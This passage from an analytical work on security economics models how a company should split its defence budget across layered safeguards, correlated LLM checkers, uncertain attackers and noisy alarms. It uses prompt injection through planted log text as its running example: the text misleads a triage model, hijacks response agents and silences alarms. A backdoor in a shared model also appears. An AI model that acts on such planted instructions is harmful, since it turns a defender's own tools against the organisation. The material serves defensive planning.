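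Choi's firm also counts only its own losses, although a breach can harm its customers and partners. The model has no attacker who makes choices, so a fall in the price of an attack from $429 to $168 would not change the required spending. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the same fall would raise the deterrence threshold and could move the company's next dollar from discovery to repair.

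## Adding layers or strengthening what the layers share

A company with money left for hardening can buy another safeguard or improve the ones it has. The better choice depends on how the safeguards combine and whether an attacker could defeat them all through one weakness.

Suppose an attacker plants text in the company's logs to get the payment servers isolated. He has to mislead the triage model, get his command past a filter on the endpoint-response agent, and persuade the human approver to consent. These safeguards are in series, or layered, because he must defeat all of them. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, he succeeds 0.1% of the time.

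The attacker could also isolate the servers by taking over the endpoint-response agent, the credential store or the update channel. Any one of them is enough, so they form a weakest-link system. If each falls to 10% of attacks and he tries all three, he succeeds 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time.

### The cost of defending many fronts

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a defender who has to hold several fronts against an attacker who needs to win only one. A simple version of this contest shows how badly the defender can do. The defender spends $d$ and the attacker spends $a$ on each of $n$ fronts, and the defender holds each front with probability $q = d/(a+d)$. Holding every front is worth $V$ to the defender.

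One more dollar on a front raises $q$ by $q(1-q)/d$, and so raises the chance of holding all the fronts by $q^n(1-q)/d$. The defender should stop when that gain is worth exactly a dollar, which gives $d = Vq^n(1-q)$. After paying for all $n$ fronts, the defender is left with

$$Vq^n\left[1 - n(1-q)\right].$$

This falls to zero when $n = 1/(1-q)$. An evenly matched defender ($q = 0.5$) gains nothing with two fronts. If an advantage at every front raises $q$ to 0.9, it falls to zero at ten fronts. Clark and Konrad find that with many fronts the defender's payoff is zero even with such an advantage, and that the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

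The company can hardly leave its credential store undefended, but it can reduce the number of fronts it has to defend. Deleting tokens that no agent needs would remove one front, and so would taking away an agent's power to isolate payment servers.

With layers, the attacker rather than the defender must win everywhere, and an attacker evenly matched with the defender gains nothing from a target with two layers.

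### Dividing a budget between two layers

Atkinson and Kress (2023), in *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, model each layer as a race between the attacker's attempt to get through and the defender's attempt to detect him. The defender puts a share $x_i$ of the budget into layer $i$, and the attacker puts in a share $y_i$ of his. His chance of getting through both layers is

$$\frac{\alpha_1 y_1}{\alpha_1 y_1 + x_1} \times \frac{\alpha_2 y_2}{\alpha_2 y_2 + x_2},$$

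where $\alpha_i$ measures how effective the attacker is at that layer compared with the defender, if each commits everything to it.

When neither side knows the other's split, both should choose the same one, with

$$x_1 = y_1 = \frac{\alpha_2+1}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+2}.$$

Suppose the triage model is the weaker layer, with $\alpha_1 = 2$, and the filter on the agent's commands is the stronger, with $\alpha_2 = 0.5$. The company should then spend a third of its budget on the triage model and two-thirds on the filter. If the attacker needed to defeat only one of the two, we could find the best split by swapping the two sides in the formula, which would reverse the shares.

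| | Attacker must defeat both | Attacker must defeat either one |
|---|---|---|
| Share spent on the triage model | 33% | 67% |
| Share spent on the command filter | 67% | 33% |
| Attacker's chance of success | 22% | 78% |

A company with layered defences does better to strengthen its strongest layer, because one solid layer is enough to stop the attack. The advice to fix the weakest part first suits a weakest-link system.

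Knowing the attacker's split helps a little. If the company knows that he divides his effort equally, it should put only 12.5% into the triage model, which cuts his chance to 19.8%. But if he then finds out and adjusts, his chance rises to 24.0%. The one-third split holds his chance to 22.2% whatever he does, so the company gains nothing by hiding it. In the audits of rule sets, by contrast, the company had to keep each day's choice secret.

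The best way to split the budget changes if the outer layer is valuable on its own. Atkinson and Kress let the attacker stop after breaching the first layer and collect part of the prize. With the figures above, he sometimes does so once that part exceeds about 26% of the whole, and the company should then move money to the triage model. They also consider a chance that the first layer alone gives him everything he wants, for instance because an employee has emailed a sensitive file to an outer server. If that chance is 20%, the triage model's share of the budget rises from 33% to 47%.

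Atkinson and Kress had no data from which to estimate $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and they mostly assume that effort spent on one layer is useless at the other. That assumption is doubtful for an attacker who uses AI agents, since he may be able to run the same agent at full strength against each layer. If he can, the company in the example should abandon the triage model and put everything into the filter, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 33%.

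Extra layers also help much less when only the defender has to divide resources between them. With $\alpha = 1$ and a fixed defence budget, if both sides have to divide their resources, each new layer halves the attacker's chance of success, from 50% with one layer to 25% with two and 12.5% with three. If only the defender has to, the attacker's chance falls from 50% to 44% and then 42%, and it never drops below 37% however many layers there are.

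### Many attempts against many layers

Extra layers help much more if the company can pay for each one without weakening the others. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asks how many layers would be enough if AI let attackers make vast numbers of attempts. Computer worms already attack on that scale, but they repeat one technique, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn instead considers attempts that differ enough to succeed or fail independently.

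Let each of $n$ layers fail with probability $p$. One attempt gets through all of them with probability $p^n$ and is stopped with probability $1-p^n$. The defence stops all $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p^n)^N$, so the chance of at least one breach is

$$L = 1 - (1-p^n)^N.$$

When $L$ is small, it is close to $Np^n$, so one extra layer roughly offsets a $1/p$-fold increase in the number of attempts. With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one breach 63% of the time. Three more layers bring that probability back to 0.1%. Against a million attempts, the company would need nine layers in all to keep it there.

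Weak layers offset less of the growth in attacks. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, and five attempts against ten layers have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts would take about 17 more layers. That is a small increase compared with the millionfold growth in attempts, but it is a lot of software to buy and put up with.

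Lohn reaches a similar result for layers that only slow the attacker down until someone notices him. If the attacker takes time $\tau$ to get through each layer and the defender detects him at rate $\lambda$, he passes $n$ layers unseen with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau n}$. If both sides become twice as fast, this probability stays the same, although a faster attacker can make more attempts. With $\lambda\tau = 1$, about 21 layers keep the chance of any breach in a million attempts to about 0.1%.

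### Attackers who learn from failure

The analysis so far has assumed that each attempt starts from scratch, but Lohn also models attackers who keep their progress between attempts. Once an attacker gets past a layer, it stays open to him until the defender detects him, removes him and repairs everything. The model assumes that attackers don't share what they learn.

On average he fails $(1-p)/p$ times before breaking a layer, so $n$ layers cost him $n(1-p)/p$ failures. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability $u$, Lohn puts his chance of breaking every layer unseen at $u^{n(1-p)/p}$. With $N_A$ attackers, the chance of at least one breach is

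$$L = 1 - \left(1 - u^{\,n(1-p)/p}\right)^{N_A}.$$

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break ($p = 0.05$), and the defender notices 5% of attempts ($u = 0.95$). An attacker fails 15 × 19 = 285 times on average before breaking every layer, and the probability that all 285 failures go unnoticed is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2 million. For 100,000 attackers, the formula gives a 4.4% chance of a breach, which agrees with Lohn's figure of less than 5%.

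The formula, however, uses the average number of failures, and the attackers who get through are mostly the lucky ones who failed far less often than average. An attacker fails exactly $k$ times at a layer with probability $(1-p)^k p$. Averaging $u^k$ over every possible $k$ gives his true chance of passing one layer unseen:

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)u} = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.513.$$

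For 15 layers this is 0.513¹⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, a breach is almost certain.

| Defence against 100,000 attackers | Lohn's formula | Allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers | 4.4% | 99% |
| 22 layers | 0.005% | 4.1% |
| 30 layers | Below 0.00001% | 0.02% |
| 15 layers, twice the detection rate | Below 0.00001% | 1.2% |
| 15 layers, each twice as hard to break | Below 0.00001% | 0.9% |

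Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because a moderate improvement in the defence offsets an enormous number of attackers. But the company would need 22 layers instead of 15 to keep the chance of a breach below 5%. Few companies could run even 15, so improving detection at the existing layers is probably more practical than adding more.

### When all the layers fail together

These formulas also assume that the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because they share a weakness. In the company's SOC, the triage model and both response agents might run on the same language model, and all three depend on the same logs. They also get updates through the same channel, and a single faulty CrowdStrike update disabled many machines at once through a shared channel. On an attack graph, a shared weakness is a route around every layer, so a cut that leaves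 it out doesn't protect the goal.

If $c$ is the chance of a common cause, the chance that all $n$ layers fail is

$$c + (1-c)p^n.$$

However many layers the company adds, the chance that they all fail never falls below $c$, the chance that a common cause defeats them all. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 0.1% of the time if they are independent. A 2% chance of a common cause raises this to about 2.1%, more than 20 times as high. Adding a fourth such layer then lowers the total only to about 2.0%, while halving the chance of a common cause lowers it to about 1.1%.

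Some shared weaknesses come and go, like a fault that leaves every part without logs for half an hour. Others are lasting flaws that are either present or not, like a backdoor in a model that several parts use. The two kinds have different effects over many attempts, so the last two columns show the chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts for each.

| Defence | One attempt | 100 attempts, weakness comes and goes | 100 attempts, lasting flaw |
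|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no common cause | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Three layers, 2% common cause | 2.1% | 88% | 11.3% |
| Four layers, 2% common cause | 2.01% | 87% | 3.0% |
| Three layers, 1% common cause | 1.1% | 67% | 10.4% |

If the weakness the layers share comes and goes, a persistent attacker will eventually strike while it is present, and the company should spend on reducing it. If it is a lasting flaw, repeated attempts don't make it more likely to exist, but they do make it more likely that one will get past three independent layers. A fourth layer is then the better purchase, at least until most of the remaining risk comes from the flaw itself. An attacker who knows that the flaw exists needs only one attempt, however many layers share it.

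### How often language models make the same mistakes

An obvious way to add a layer is to have a second language model check the first one's verdicts. The value of this check depends on how often both models are wrong about the same alert.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

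Models' errors also overlap in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on the test, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

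A triage verdict has only two answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The company therefore needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

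If the company's models behaved the same way, a triage model and a checker that each had an 8% error rate would both be wrong on the same 5.1% of alerts, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The checker would catch 36% of the triage model's errors instead of 92%.

A weaker model might catch more. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. If two models err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

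$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.08$, $p_2 = 0.34$ and $\rho = 0.07$, the triage model and the weak checker are both wrong on 3.6% of alerts, so the checker catches about 55% of the triage model's errors. But it would also wrongly dispute about 30% of all alerts, compared with 3% for the strong checker, and somebody would have to settle each dispute.

Larger panels of models run into the same limit. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they supply about as much information as

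$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they were unanimous they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, where independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

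Using only one model from each family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the questions where at least 80% of those people agreed.

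Nobody in these studies was trying to make the models fail. An attacker would look for text that misleads both the triage model and its checker, which could make shared errors more common than in ordinary use. Shah's hijack rates varied widely between models, so some attacks will fail against one of the two models, but we can't work out from separate success rates how often the same text would defeat both.

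Average correlation can also miss a weakness that only some of the models share. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers for 20% of their test pairs so that a group of models with the same bias towards an answer's position outvoted the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. A strategic attacker needs to mislead only enough models to decide the vote.

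The company can get more independence by adding a check that works differently from the existing ones. A fixed rule that stops the endpoint-response agent from isolating payment servers doesn't take the planted text as input, so the text can't affect it. An approver who sees the original log entries can notice what a corrupted summary leaves out. Neither check helps if the attacker has already removed the entries from the logs, so log collection remains a shared point of failure that the company has to harden directly.

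Before paying for a second model, the company can run both models on past alerts whose cause it knows and count how many of the triage model's errors the checker repeats. It shouldn't use another model to supply the correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker ones, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they make the same mistake. The sample also has to be large, because at an 8% error rate 100 alerts would contain only about eight errors. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 80, enough to distinguish a checker that repeats a third of them from one that repeats two-thirds. Some of the alerts should contain planted text, since the errors an attacker can cause may differ from the ones the models make on their own.

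## Allocating when the attacker and the weak points are uncertain

The calculations so far have used figures that a company rarely has. It may not know what an attacker wants, what he can do, or which parts of its own defence are weak. These unknowns affect the budget in different ways, and the company can resolve some of them only by watching what attackers do.

### What the attacker values

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences. A successful attack on target $i$ earns the attacker $a_i$ and costs the defender $d_i$, and the two can differ because an attacker may care about publicity or ease as well as damage. The defender spends money to lower each attack's chance of success, $p_i$. The attacker sees the result and attacks the target with the highest $a_ip_i$. The defender has only a probability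 distribution for the $a_i$, so with two targets it minimises

$$\Pr(a_1p_1 > a_2p_2)\,p_1d_1 + \Pr(a_2p_2 > a_1p_1)\,p_2d_2.$$

Suppose the company is dividing money between its update channel, where a successful attack costs $3 million, and its triage model, where one costs $600,000. Attacks on an unhardened part always succeed, and each unit of money halves that chance. The company doesn't know which part the attacker prefers, so it puts the chance of an attack on the update channel at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. (This is exact if its beliefs about the attacker's two gains follow independent exponential distributions with the same average.)

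| Units on update channel | Units on triage model | Success chance, update channel | Success chance, triage model | Chance that he attacks the update channel | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | $1,800,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 71% | 50% | $1,270,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 33% | $900,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $900,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 20% | $630,000 |
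| 1.76 | 0.24 | 30% | 85% | 26% | $606,000 |

The company should leave the triage model undefended if it has one unit to spend, but spend a little there if it has two. In this example, leaving the triage model undefended is best with one unit if an attack on the update channel would cost the company at least 2.9 times as much as an attack on the triage model. With two units, the ratio must be at least 8.6. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), which summarises the same model, concludes more generally that leaving a target undefended makes most sense when the budget is tight and the targets differ widely in value.

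A part can also be too secure. Suppose an attack on either part has a 50% chance of success, and someone offers to cut that chance to 25% for the triage model for free. The company should refuse, because the chance of an attack on the update channel would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected loss from $900,000 to $1,050,000. Even the update channel can be too secure, but in this example only when an attack on it is less than about a tenth as likely to succeed as one on the triage model.

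These results assume that the attacker always attacks something and that there are few targets. If the company has 10,000 similar laptops and the attacker will hit one of them for a loss of $100,000, the expected loss per laptop is only $10, so a $50 improvement to every laptop isn't worth buying. Bier proves that, as the number of indistinguishable targets grows, a single defender should eventually protect none of them. The defender then gains more by spending on a few targets that attackers especially want, or on measures that make every attack harder to carry out.

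### What the attacker can do

Bier also considers an attacker who stays away unless $a_ip_i$ exceeds $K$, which covers the cost of the attack and the value of his other options. A small increase in a low $K$ makes hardening more worthwhile because hardening can now deter him, but a further increase in an already high $K$ makes it less worthwhile because he is unlikely to attack anyway. Bier interprets the rise in American security spending after the September 2001 attacks as a response to learning that al-Qaeda's $K$ was lower than people had believed.

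A company may also be unsure of the attacker's resources. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) models them as drawn from a probability distribution. *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues) studies contests in which one side's budget has two possible values and is known only to that side.

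When a company could face either of two attackers, a small change in their odds can sharply change the best amount to spend on defence. In Ebel and Mitra's example, with money in units of $100,000, deterring an attacker who pays 1 per attempt costs the company 6.88. Deterring one who pays 0.5 would cost more than the breach. If the company spends 6.88 and faces the attacker who pays 0.5, he has a 50% chance of breaking in, and the company's expected total cost is 11.88. Spending 6.88 still minimizes the expected total cost across both attackers as long as the chance of facing the one who pays 0.5 is below about 50%. At 51%, the best amount is only about 2. Nobody can estimate that chance to within a percentage point, but near the threshold both amounts give an expected total cost of about 9.4, so the choice between them matters little.

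### Worst cases or probabilities

Adversarial risk analysis deals with such gaps by putting probabilities on the attacker's choices. The defender models his decision, assigns probabilities to whatever it doesn't know about his aims and resources, and works out what he would do in each case. This gives a probability for every attack, and the defender then minimises its own expected loss. The calculation for the update channel and the triage model had this form. A worst-case planner instead assumes that the attacker will do whatever hurts most. With two units to spend, the approaches give different plans:

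| Plan | Expected loss if the company's beliefs are right | Loss if he picks the more damaging part |
|---|---|---|
| Best on probabilities (1.76 and 0.24 units) | $606,000 | $887,000 |
| Best in the worst case (2 and 0 units) | $630,000 | $750,000 |

Supporters of probabilities object that worst-case planning assumes the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. Bier observes that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on defending against smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because attackers may have no smallpox or may fear infecting their own communities. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, call assuming a fully strategic attacker a limitation and include both strategic and less strategic attackers in one model.

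Worst-case planners reply that the probabilities rest on little evidence, and that an attacker who learns them can exploit them, as in Brown and Cox's example of the experts' ranked list. In the table, the worst-case plan costs $24,000 more on average and protects the company against an extra loss of $137,000 if its beliefs are wrong. That seems worthwhile, but the extra cost can be much larger when the worst case is unlikely.

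With either approach, the defender still needs to know how the attacker measures success. Barth and colleagues describe a defender with a budget of 9 and two targets, worth 1 and 10 to the attacker, judging from their figures. If the attacker wants the most profit, the defender should spend all 9 on the larger target, which leaves a profit of 1 from attacking either. But if the attacker wants the highest return per dollar, this plan is disastrous, because attacking the undefended smaller target costs nothing.

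### Hardening that reveals a weak part

The company usually knows more about its own weak parts than the attacker does. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if someone attacks it, but may also show the attacker where to strike. Powell (2007) analyses this dilemma in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*.

Suppose testing has shown that attacks succeed 60% of the time on one of the company's two response agents and 20% of the time on the other. The attacker knows that one agent is weaker but not which one. Each unit of hardening lowers the attack success rate by 10 percentage points on the agent that receives it.

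| Plan | What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | Picks an agent at random | 40% |
| One unit on the weak agent, in public | Attacks the hardened agent | 50% |
| Half a unit on each agent, in public | Picks an agent at random | 35% |
| One unit on the weak agent, in secret | Picks an agent at random | 35% |

Hardening the weak agent in public is worse than doing nothing if the attacker correctly takes the hardening as a sign of weakness. But if he always attacked the hardened agent, the company could harden the sound one as bait, so he can't rely on that sign. Powell finds that when weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, secrecy generally matters more than vulnerability, so the defender spends the same way whichever site is weak.

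The answer can change when weak sites are easier to improve. If one unit cut the attacker's chance of success against the weak agent from 60% to 10%, the company could harden that agent openly. The attacker would then turn to the other agent and succeed 20% of the time, compared with 25% if the company had split the unit. This may be common with AI agents, because removing one careless permission can fix a serious weakness.

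When the company isn't hiding a weak part, announcing protection is often better than keeping it secret. Bier and colleagues find that their defender prefers a public allocation to a secret one, because it can always announce the plan it would have used in secret. Announcing therefore can't leave the defender worse off, and it may steer the attacker towards less damaging targets. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) likewise finds that advertising strong protection can deter attackers, since those who want money tend to go where protection is weaker.

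Bier lists several situations in which secrecy or deception may still help:

- The defence comes in whole units and there are too few to go round, as with air marshals on flights. The company's daily audits are similar.
- The attacker doesn't know which targets are valuable. Extra protection would tell him, while decoy systems ("honeypots") can mislead him.
- The attacker enjoys beating strong defences, as some hackers do, so advertising them attracts him.
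- The defender has spent its money badly and would only direct attackers to the valuable targets it neglected.

The company could therefore announce that it signs every update and limits what its agents can do, but keep quiet about which agent failed its last test.

### Waiting to see what attackers hit

Sometimes the company doesn't know its weak parts either. Böhme and Moore (2010) show that it can then be rational to leave some known threats unaddressed and wait. In their model, the iterated weakest link, a defender faces $n$ threats and can block each with its own countermeasure. The defender estimates what each attack would cost the attacker, but the true costs differ from these estimates by random amounts with spread $\sigma$. In each round the defender chooses which threats to block. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest open attack if it is profitable. The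 defender sees which attack he used and can block it in the next round.

Similarly, when UK banks introduced chip and PIN cards, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected some of this, but not that it would happen so quickly.

In Böhme and Moore's numerical example, a $1 million asset faces 25 threats. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The estimated cost to the attacker is $15,000 for the cheapest attack and rises in steps of $1,000 for the others. The table compares a defender who has one chance to buy countermeasures with one who can add more after each attack. Returns are percentages of security spending.

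| Uncertainty $\sigma$ | One chance: countermeasures | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can add later: initial countermeasures | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, 11 countermeasures are enough because the cheapest remaining attack costs $26,000 and would earn the attacker only $25,000 (assuming the attacker gains what the defender loses). With a little uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once adds an extra countermeasure as insurance. With a lot, that defender buys none, because any purchase is likely to miss the weakest link. A defender who can buy more later starts with fewer countermeasures and suffers more attacks than a cautious one-time buyer, but earns a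 better return because the later money is spent where it is needed.

Waiting has less of an advantage if countermeasures have large set-up costs, which at moderate uncertainty lead the defender to buy more of them at the start. Testing can replace some of the waiting. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include secure engineering before a system goes live, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about its flaws and makes attacks costlier. In the table, reducing $\sigma$ from 4 to 1 raises the patient defender's return from 35.2% to 52.8%, not counting the cost of the tests. Waiting is sensible here only because each successful attack that reveals a weak point costs just 2.5% of the asset's value.

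### Moving the budget towards attacked steps

Barth and colleagues, whose minimum-cut rule gives the best fixed defence when only one goal matters, also give a rule for a defender who starts with no map of the attack graph. After each attack, the defender learns which steps the attacker used and how hard each is to defend, and then divides its budget again. The share for step $e$ is

$$\frac{\beta^{-N(e)/w(e)}}{\sum_{e'}\beta^{-N(e')/w(e')}},$$

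where $N(e)$ is the number of attacks that have used the step and $w(e)$ is its attack surface. The sum covers only the steps that have appeared in attacks. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the defender reacts. A very small $\beta$ would send almost the whole budget after the latest attacks, so Barth and colleagues move $\beta$ closer to 1 as attacks accumulate.

For example, let $\beta$ stay at 2/3 and let both parts have an attack surface of 1, so each attack multiplies a part's weight by 1.5.

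| Attack | Part attacked | Triage model's share afterwards | Update channel's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage model | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Update channel | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Update channel | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | Update channel | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | Triage model | 40% | 60% |

A company that reacts to attacks never has to guess what the attacker values, because it can infer this from his choices. It also benefits if he makes mistakes. If a software company finds five equally serious flaws and attackers know of only one, reacting to attacks lets it concentrate on that one instead of dividing its effort equally.

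Barth and colleagues prove that, over $T$ attacks on a graph with $|E|$ steps, the attacker's average profit exceeds what he would have made against the best fixed defence by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|E|}{2T}} + \frac{B\left(\ln|E| + \overline{1/w}\right)}{T},$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\overline{1/w}$ is the average of $1/w(e)$. On the company's earlier attack graph, with seven steps and a budget of $300,000, the best fixed defence made every attack cost at least $100,000. The bound then gives these guarantees:

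| Attacks so far | Most that the attacker saves per attack | Lowest guaranteed average cost per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $165,000 | None |
| 100 | $37,000 | $63,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The rule may do better than this in practice, but no purely reactive rule can remove the delay. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose between two identical routes, past attacks don't help predict the next one. The guarantee is therefore useful for frequent small attacks, such as planted log text, but nearly useless for an attack that a company sees once a decade.

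It also depends on three conditions. First, the company must be able to survive any single attack, because it puts no budget into defending a step until it has seen an attacker use it, so the first attack through that step meets no defence. If the first malicious update destroys the company's backups, or the first theft from the credential store exposes every customer's records, the company may have nothing left to protect. Second, the company must be able to move its budget freely. It can reassign analysts' time, but it can't reallocate money already spent on retraining a model. Third, the company must be able to see the attacks.

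Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee limits the attacker's gain rather than the company's loss. A hijacker who isolates the payment servers might earn almost nothing while costing the company $1 million. A sensible compromise would be to protect the update channel and the credential store in advance and allocate only the rest of the budget in response to attacks.

### Prevention and recovery when alarms are noisy

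The company also has to decide what to do about attacks it may have missed. Paarporn and Xu's *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests* models a defender that divides a budget between preventing compromises and recovering from them, against an attacker who chooses where to put his own resources. The defender can't see which computers the attacker has compromised, so it has to decide both parts of its plan in advance.

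Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, give each computer an alarm but leave out the attacker's choices. The defender first spends money on prevention. It then sees the alarms, updates its estimate of each computer's chance of compromise, and divides the remaining money to speed up recovery. An alarm sounds with probability $p$ if the computer is compromised and $q$ if it isn't. If the chance of compromise was $\gamma$ beforehand, an alarm raises it to

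$$\hat\gamma = \frac{p\gamma}{p\gamma + q(1-\gamma)}.$$

For computers that are otherwise alike and have no recovery resources yet, the best share of recovery money is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat\gamma}$, the square root of the estimated chance of compromise. Suppose each of the company's two response agents has a 20% chance of compromise, and an alarm sounds with probability $p = 0.9$ for a compromised agent and $q = 0.1$ for an uncompromised one. If only one agent's alarm sounds, that agent's chance of compromise rises to 69% and the other's falls to 3%. The first agent should then get 84% of the recovery money.

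Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues find that a defender with better alarms should spend more on prevention and less on recovery, because accurate alarms make each dollar of recovery go further. Their proof considers only what happens after an alarm sounds, not after it stays silent, but their numerical solutions show the same pattern. In a simulation with two computers and perfect alarms, alarms helped most when a computer's chance of compromise was about 10%, which is low enough for a defender without alarms to neglect it. (Their theorem about this contradicts itself near zero, so the simulation is the better guide.)

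### When the attacker can influence the alarm

These results assume that the defender knows $p$ and $q$ and that the attacker doesn't adapt. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues list both as open problems. The assumptions are especially doubtful when the alarm comes from a triage model. Planted text succeeded 68% of the time against Pandey and Bhujang's undefended model, which would leave $p$ at 0.32.

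Suppose the attacker hijacks one response agent, keeps its alarm silent and sets off the other agent's alarm as a decoy. Let recovery take $1 + 1/x$ hours, where $x$ is the agent's share of the recovery money.

| How the company treats the alarms | Share for the agent with the alarm | Recovery if that agent is compromised | Recovery if the silent agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes $p = 0.9$ | 84% | 2.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
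| Assumes $p = 0.32$ | 63% | 2.6 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Ignores them | 50% | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Against this attacker, trusting the alarms is much worse than ignoring them. The company should use the detection rate it measures while its red team tries to fool the model, not the rate on ordinary alerts.

The company may not know whether a given attacker can interfere with the alarm. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) studies a defender who relies on a noisy signal without knowing which opponents can turn it into pure noise. This uncertainty makes a silent alarm less reassuring. With $p = 0.9$, a silent alarm implies a 3% chance that the agent is compromised, but the chance is 13% if half of all intruders can silence the alarm.

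An attacker who controls what the company sees can also manipulate the learning rule. If he hides his attacks on the update channel and makes obvious ones on the triage model, the rule allocates the whole budget to the triage model. As the company spends more there, the decoy attacks become harder, but the hidden ones stay as easy as before. The company can limit the damage by reserving a minimum share of the budget for parts that nobody seems to have attacked, and by having analysts check a random sample of closed alerts against the original logs.

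The result on noisy alarms implies that a company with unreliable alarms should move money from prevention to recovery, but this works only if the recovery doesn't wait for an alarm. For example, if the company replaces its tokens and rebuilds its agents from clean copies every night, a hidden hijack lasts at most a day, unless the attacker has also reached the copies or the case notes that the agents share.

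## Who pays for a critical part that many defenders share

An AI laboratory trained the company's triage model, a security vendor wrote its endpoint software, and volunteers maintain some of the open-source libraries that its log collection uses. Thousands of other organisations may depend on the same suppliers. A flaw in one of these products threatens every organisation that uses it, but each counts only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on security, as the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model does.

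### How separate efforts combine

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, asks what happens when the reliability of a system depends on the efforts of several parties. He distinguishes three cases:

- **Total effort:** reliability depends on the sum of the efforts. A shared library is like this if each firm's audit finds different flaws.
- **Weakest link:** reliability depends on the smallest effort. If several firms can publish changes to the library, an attacker needs only the account of the most careless one.
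- **Best shot:** reliability depends on the largest effort. If one firm works out how to detect a new attack and publishes the rule, the others can copy it.

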